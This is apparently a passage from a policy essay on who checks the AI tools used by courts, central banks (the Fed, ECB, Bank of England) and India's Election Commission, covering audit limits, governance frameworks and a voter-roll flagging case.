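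This arrangement depends on legislators staying out of ongoing court cases. Under the British Parliament's sub judice rule, members generally do not discuss such cases in debates, motions or questions. Carr called the rule a critical safeguard for judges' independence.

Grassley's letters came close to interfering with the courts. Both lawsuits were still going on when he wrote, and one concerned a law on diversity programmes, about which his party has strong views. In his favour, he waited until the judges had replaced their orders, and he asked how they had prepared the orders, not who should win. The judges answered through the Administrative Office, which gave them some distance from him. But his question about who drafted and reviewed the opinion concerned the private workings of a judge's chambers. If a senator sent that question to every judge who ruled against his party, it would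 be intimidation.

The following table applies the distinction to the tenant's case, in which an AI summary omitted the landlord's letter.

| Question from a committee | Who should answer | When |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the summarising tool leave out a decisive document in tests? | Court administrators | At any time |
| What did the tool cost, and who approved it? | Court administrators | At any time |
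| How many orders did judges withdraw last year because of AI errors? | Court administrators | At any time |
| Did staff use AI to prepare this order? | The judge, through the administrators | Only after the judge has withdrawn the order or the case is over; until then the parties can ask in court |
| Why did the judge give the landlord's letter no weight? | Nobody; an appeal court reviews the judgment | Never |

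American court administrators probably could not answer the third question today, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track even how judges respond to AI in parties' filings. It publishes figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it to. Congress could extend that requirement to orders withdrawn because of AI errors, which could be counted without discussing the merits of any case.

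## Central banks and election commissions: their own AI rules and who checks them

Central banks write most of the rules for their own use of AI, as courts do. But the laws that make them independent usually protect particular tasks, above all setting interest rates, and leave auditors, regulators and judges some access to the rest. Election commissions need protection because the government of the day competes in the elections they run.

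### What three central banks do with AI

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Christopher Waller, the governor who oversees the Reserve Banks, described their shared AI platform in *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026). Every Reserve Bank employee can use it to draft, summarise and sort documents. Waller said staff summarise background papers for meetings, but he specified "non-FOMC" papers, meaning those not for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates.

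Another use of AI is more closely tied to interest rates. The Reserve Banks interview businesses and community leaders about local conditions, and analysts now use AI to find themes and changes in mood in the notes. Economists then interpret the results. If the tool missed early complaints about rents because each interviewee worded them differently, the economists, like the tenant's judge, would have a readable summary that lacks the important point.

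At an event in Frankfurt, Waller described the Federal Reserve's limits on AI. According to American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails*, economists experiment in a sandbox (a closed test environment) with models from Amazon's cloud service. These may be older models because the Federal Reserve checks each one before releasing it to staff. Researchers may not put sensitive policy information on a laptop and run AI on it during a flight.

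The Reserve Banks are also making AI part of employees' performance goals. "AI use is not optional", Waller said. Chinese judges, by contrast, have a written right to decline a tool. These goals get people to learn new software, but an analyst whose appraisal depends on using it has one more reason to accept its output when busy.

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses AI in preparing interest rate decisions. Its chief economist, Philip Lane, described in a speech a model that forecasts inflation, called a quantile regression forest (ECB, 2026). The model consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods into groups by conditions such as whether energy prices rose quickly. Each tree also assigns the period being forecast to one of its groups, and the inflation rates recorded in those groups give a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Staff use the middle of the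 range as a benchmark for their short-term projections, and the edges to judge the risk of very high or very low inflation. They use a technique called Shapley values to estimate how much each input moved the forecast.

Generative AI also drafts summaries of the ECB's telephone interviews with large companies and proposes a numerical score for each. This has cut the time per write-up from about an hour to 20 to 30 minutes. Experts review all AI output before anyone uses it, Lane said, and the bank aims to bring AI into most of its processes.

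The ECB also supervises the euro area's largest banks. Pedro Machado, a member of its Supervisory Board, described the tools for that work in *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025). Delphi combines market indicators with social media information to warn supervisors of emerging risks at each bank. Heimdall reads the questionnaires that banks submit when the ECB assesses whether someone is fit to help run a bank, translates them where necessary and highlights passages for review. Every use of AI needs an internal assessment of its operational risks before staff may build even a prototype in the ECB's shared Virtual Lab.

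Machado named five risks, including invented answers, loss of skills, and banks using AI to write reports that supervisors then read with AI. To counter the last, supervisors sample raw data and question anything that looks too neat. ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, a commentary on the speech, notes that the list omits bias and asks whether bias is irrelevant to the ECB's tools. It could matter in Heimdall, which helps to assess individual people. If Heimdall translates Lithuanian less well than French, a Lithuanian candidate's answers could look evasive.

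The Bank of England gives all its staff Microsoft's Copilot. It published *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (2025) to explain its plans to employees and the public. A committee led by its chief data officer and chief information officer writes the policies, and staff report progress to an internal board of executives. The Bank also plans a central repository of all its AI projects. Three ministers asked how the Bank was helping financial firms to adopt AI, and two of its deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026), replied by letter. They gave one paragraph to the Bank's own use of AI, which they said can potentially help to forecast economic growth and bank distress. The yearly reports they promised will cover how the Bank regulates firms.

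The Bank has been less consistent about AI and decisions. According to QA Financial's *AI testing takes centre stage in Bank of England's data transformation*, James Benford, then the chief data officer, said the Bank does not use AI to make decisions. But the strategy includes, where appropriate, "decision automation", which its glossary defines as decision-making without any human involvement. The glossary's examples, such as fraud detection, suggest this means routine tasks and not setting interest rates. The strategy also excludes traditional statistical models from its definition of AI, so the AI committee's rules would not apply to a conventional forecasting model. Such a model could mislead the committee that sets interest rates as badly as an AI model could.

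### Ten actions and three groups of checkers

The nearest thing to a common standard comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a forum. Risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States produced BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). They recommend ten actions:

1. Set up an AI committee with members from different disciplines and enough seniority.
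2. Define principles for responsible use.
3. Write an AI framework and update existing guidance.
4. Keep an inventory of AI tools.
5. Map which processes could benefit from AI and who has a stake in them.
6. Assess risks and controls in detail before testing a tool or putting it into use.
7. Monitor tools and compliance regularly.
8. Report anomalies and incidents to the committee.
9. Train the workforce.
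10. Keep reviewing and adapting the framework.

The inventory is an internal AI register, and the risk assessment serves as an impact assessment. The task force found no need for entirely new methods. It advises banks to adapt the "three lines of defence" model already used in the financial industry, in which staff, risk managers and internal auditors check the same tool in turn.

If a central bank wants AI to summarise its interviews with businesses, the economists who will use the tool are responsible for its risks. They must show that it has a clear benefit, test it, and watch for data drift, which happens when new interviews no longer resemble its training data. Risk managers in another department supply the assessment method, challenge the economists' conclusions and check the tool against the bank's policies. Internal auditors, who work for neither group, then examine whether the controls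 are adequate and whether the tool is secure, fair and transparent.

This is more demanding than anything in the English or American guidance for judges, because people who gain nothing from the tool must review it. The task force also suggests analysing network traffic to find "shadow AI", tools that staff use without telling the IT department. That would catch an office like the one in Minas Gerais that secretly kept using ChatGPT, provided its staff used the court's network.

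The task force's advice is not binding, and the BIS cannot punish a bank that ignores it. All three groups of checkers also work for the bank itself, and none of the ten actions involves publishing the inventory or the auditors' findings. The advice to start with processes that are not critical may already be out of date, since the ECB's forecasts feed into its most important decision. BIS's *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (2025) surveyed central banks and found that they were rapidly adopting new data science techniques.

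### Independence for tasks

In 1999 the EU created an anti-fraud office, OLAF, which could investigate any EU body. The ECB decided that only its internal audit department would investigate fraud at the bank. The European Commission sued, and the ECB argued in court that its own checks were enough. The European Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in July 2003, in *Commission v ECB*. The court's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank (ECB)* (2003) summarises the ruling.

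The ECB claimed that its independence covered its internal organisation and staff as well as its monetary policy. It argued that because OLAF was part of the Commission, even the threat of an investigation could put pressure on the people who set interest rates. The ECB conceded that this was extremely unlikely, but said that nervous financial markets might react even to the appearance of influence. It also pointed out that its auditors answered directly to its president and had complete operational independence.

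The European Court of Justice rejected all of these arguments. The judges held that the treaty protects the ECB from influence over its "tasks" but does not exempt it from every rule of EU law. They noted that the ECB was already subject to review by the court and control by the EU's auditors, and found that it had not shown how a fraud investigation would stop it from doing its work independently. They also dismissed the concern that markets might misunderstand OLAF's role, because other people's lack of information could not make a law unlawful. The ECB could still set conditions for investigations to protect matters specific to its tasks, but it had to show that any restriction was necessary. Three weeks later the ECB accepted the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *European Central Bank accepts it will have to let OLAF carry out* (2003).

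The ruling concerned fraud, but its reasoning extends to AI. If an EU law requires public bodies to test their software or record what it does, the ECB must comply unless it can show that compliance would interfere with one of its tasks. It could reasonably keep a regulator from seeing an inflation forecast in the week before an interest rate decision, but it would find it much harder to justify permanently withholding the forecasting tool's error rate.

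The same court gave judges broader protection in the Dutch case about files for journalists, where nobody had to show that the data protection authority would influence them. The GDPR contains an exception for courts, while the treaty contained none for the ECB. Even so, a central bank has to prove that a check would interfere with its work, while a court only has to point out that it might.

### Auditors and data protection at the ECB

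The European Court of Auditors is the EU's public auditor and, despite its name, not a court. It can examine all income and spending at most EU bodies, but the ECB's statute limits its audits of the bank to the "operational efficiency" of the management.

The two institutions have disagreed about what that includes. During an audit of how the ECB handles banks in crisis, the ECB refused to provide important evidence, according to EU Reporter, so the auditors could judge the design of its procedures but could not confirm that they worked in practice. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that by January 2019 the ECB had denied them crucial documents three times. Klaus-Heiner Lehne, then the auditors' president, said they wanted to audit only supervision, not monetary policy, because failing banks can cost taxpayers money. The ECB said it was open to cooperation, and later that year the two sides agreed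 on how to share information, but the auditors' mandate did not change.

An audit of AI could run into the same problem. The auditors could easily establish that the ECB requires a risk assessment for every tool, but they would need the supervisors' confidential file on a collapsed bank to find out whether Delphi had warned supervisors about it before the collapse.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection law in EU institutions, has a clearer mandate. The ECB's *Privacy statement for the processing of personal data* confirms that the law applies when the ECB assesses bank managers or imposes sanctions. Since October 2024, the Supervisor has had a unit that checks EU institutions' AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS* (2025). The ECB consulted the Supervisor on a draft agreement to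 share responsibility for personal data with national bank supervisors, and the Supervisor published an opinion on it (EDPS, 2025). The Supervisor can order an EU institution to stop processing data unlawfully, and it is also the ECB's regulator under the EU's AI Act.

This helps the candidate whose questionnaire Heimdall has mistranslated, but it does little about the inflation model, which mainly uses prices and other economic statistics.

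### The White House, the inspector general and Congress

The White House's budget office sets AI rules for federal agencies in memoranda. The April 2025 memorandum requires agencies to list their AI uses publicly each year and to test "high-impact" tools, meaning those that serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Its definition of an agency comes from a statute that names the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, and the Board has published compliance plans.

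The Reserve Banks are separate corporations, and the statute does not name them. Waller noted in a footnote that by "System" he meant the twelve Reserve Banks and not the Board, so the memorandum does not directly cover the platform he described. The Board supervises the Reserve Banks and could apply the same rules to them. The budget office also has less leverage over the Board than over a ministry, because the Federal Reserve funds itself, mostly from interest on the securities it holds, and does not need a yearly budget from Congress.

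A separate presidential order of February 2025 brought independent agencies under closer White House control, including review of their major draft regulations. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its bank supervision and regulation.

Unlike the federal courts, the Board has an inspector general. The chair appoints the inspector general, and two-thirds of the governors must agree to a removal. The office can examine any of the Board's programmes, including bank supervision that Reserve Banks carry out on the Board's behalf. But the chair may stop an audit that needs papers on policy decisions if their disclosure could move markets, and Congress then receives notice.

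Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, faces a stricter limit. Under a 1978 law, it may audit the Federal Reserve, but not the Fed's deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy, or staff communications about them. The House voted to lift the ban in 2012 and 2014, but the Senate passed neither bill. Supporters of the ban fear that legislators would order an audit whenever they disliked a rise in interest rates. The ban is worded broadly enough to cover AI software as well. Even a neutral check, such as measuring how often an AI summary of business interviews omitted something important, could count as auditing communications about monetary policy.

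All these arrangements assume that the governors are secure in their jobs. The law gives them terms of up to 14 years and lets the president remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, accusing her of misstatements on mortgage applications from before she joined the Board. She denies the accusation and has sued. Lower courts let her stay, and the Supreme Court left her in office while it considered the case, which it heard in January 2026. She was still in office on 4 March, with her challenge continuing (Yardeni Research, 2026), and she gave the speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* as a governor on 27 May (Cook, 2026).

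In May 2025 the Supreme Court had already let the president remove members of two labour boards for the time being, but it said its reasoning did not necessarily apply to the Federal Reserve, which it called a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Cook's case also raises the questions of what counts as cause and how closely judges may examine the president's reasons. If a president could treat any accusation as cause, the exemptions for monetary policy would offer little protection, because a governor who rejected White House advice on which AI model to trust could be removed over an unrelated accusation.

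### A forecast and a flag

Suppose a central bank that also supervises commercial banks introduces two AI tools. One forecasts inflation for the committee that sets interest rates. The other reads banks' reports and flags those that supervisors should inspect.

| Outside check | Inflation forecast | Flags for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors (ECB) | How the ECB manages the project, but not its policy | Yes, though the ECB has withheld supervisory documents |
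| European Data Protection Supervisor (ECB) | Little to examine | Yes, where the tool uses data about named people |
| Government Accountability Office (Federal Reserve) | No | Yes |
| Inspector general (Federal Reserve) | Yes, unless the chair stops the audit to protect market-sensitive papers | Yes |
| February 2025 presidential order (Federal Reserve) | Does not apply | Applies |
| Judges | Very limited review | Yes, once the central bank takes a decision against a bank |

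A central bank's inflation forecast affects everyone who has a mortgage or a job, and it gets the least outside scrutiny. If the model predicts inflation of 2.1 per cent and the true figure turns out to be 3 per cent, the committee may keep interest rates too low for months. The statistics office publishes the actual figure, though, so economists anywhere can spot the mistake. Courts have no equivalent check, because nobody later publishes the correct result of a lawsuit.

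Outsiders can also examine a central bank's forecasting without interfering in its decisions. After the Bank of England underestimated the inflation of 2021 and 2022, its board of directors asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report criticised outdated software and weaknesses in the main model, and nobody suggested that it had compromised the committee's independence. The law did not require the Bank to commission the review, however. The directors also report on their oversight in the Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), which the government presents to Parliament.

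Errors in the flagging tool are harder to see. If the tool read English and German reports well but missed warnings in Estonian ones, it could fail to flag a small Estonian bank that was running out of money. Supervisors would inspect other banks instead, and the Estonian bank would have no reason to complain. A bank that the tool flags wrongly may know only that it is being inspected, because supervisors need not reveal their internal documents.

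Outside auditors could find this fault by running the tool on the old reports of banks that later failed, counting how many it flagged, and comparing the results by language. They would not have to second-guess any supervisor's judgment about a bank that is still open. U.S. law already requires the inspector general to examine the Federal Reserve's supervision when a bank it oversees fails at a large cost to the deposit insurance fund, as happened after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Although the review comes too late to help the bank's shareholders, it can help improve the tool.

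### Flags on India's voter rolls

The Election Commission of India used software of the second kind on voters. The constitution puts the Commission in charge of the voter rolls, and the government can remove the chief commissioner only by the procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge. In late 2025 the Commission began a special revision of the rolls in several states. In West Bengal, voters had to show that they or a close relative were on the 2002 roll.

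Software then compared the entries and marked "logical discrepancies", such as a father's name that differed between the two rolls, a parent fewer than 15 years older than the voter, or more than about half a dozen people who claimed the same parent. About 12.5 million people in the state were to explain themselves or risk losing their vote. Some flags probably exposed false entries. Others caught families whose names officials had spelled differently in Bengali and English, or large families that really did have seven children.

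Voters and politicians went to the Supreme Court. On 19 January 2026 the court ordered the Commission to display the flagged names in village and ward offices, let people send a representative with their documents, and give them a receipt and a hearing. One of the judges questioned the 15-year rule, since child marriage still occurs in India. In February, because the state government and the Commission did not trust each other, the court had serving and retired judges decide the disputed entries. About 6 million entries were still undecided when the Commission published the roll at the end of that month.

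Whether this was AI depends on the part of the process. A program that subtracts one age from another and compares the answer with 15 is not AI under the BIS task force's definition, because it follows a rule a person wrote rather than inferring from its input how to produce an output. But Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, blamed many mismatches on AI that she said the Commission had used to digitise the old rolls. Software that reads scanned pages or matches names across alphabets often does rely on AI. No technical description or test results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot determine whether the Commission used it.

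Whether a program counts as AI makes no difference to a voter whose father's name is misspelled, but it affects which rules apply. An AI register or AI policy would leave out a program that follows fixed rules, even though such a program can threaten millions of votes. The Bank of England's definition of AI leaves a similar gap for statistical models. Rules that apply to any software used to select people for investigation would avoid the argument over what counts as AI.

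In October 2025 the Commission told political parties to label AI-generated campaign images across at least a tenth of the visible area, but it does not appear to have published a comparable rule for its own software. Similarly, courts have often required lawyers to disclose their use of AI while letting judges decide for themselves.

The judges who decided the disputed entries also produced an independent answer to compare with each flag, which most evaluations of AI lack. If the Commission published how many flags the judges rejected under each rule, it would know before the next revision whether the 15-year test was worth keeping.

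### Who reviews the reviewers

The voters' case worked because the people affected by the software's mistakes knew about them and could turn to someone outside the Commission. The judges did not run the revision and had no stake in defending the program. They changed the procedure during the revision but left the Commission to run the election.

Judges are much more cautious about monetary policy. In 1929 an American appeals court dismissed an investor's complaint about the Federal Reserve's credit policy, calling judicial review of such decisions an "unthinkable burden" on the banking system. The EU's Court of Justice does review the ECB's monetary measures. When it upheld a bond-buying programme in 2015, it left the ECB broad discretion but required it to examine all the relevant facts carefully and give adequate reasons. A central bank might fail that test if it relied on an AI forecast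 that none of its economists could explain. But someone would have to bring the case, and a family with an expensive mortgage has little chance of challenging an interest rate in court.

Courts review bank supervision more closely. A bank can challenge an ECB decision in the EU's General Court, which in 2018 annulled decisions about how six French banks had to count certain savings deposits. If the ECB fined a bank because an AI tool had extracted the wrong information from a report, the bank could show the judges the report.

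Courts have no such outside body above them. Auditors and legislators have some powers over courts, but only other judges can set aside a judgment or decide how far a court's independence extends.

India's Supreme Court is in the same position. It could order the Election Commission to publish the names its software had flagged and hear each person. If AI in the Supreme Court's own registry wrongly marked thousands of petitions as defective, the petitioners would have to ask the Supreme Court itself for the same remedy.
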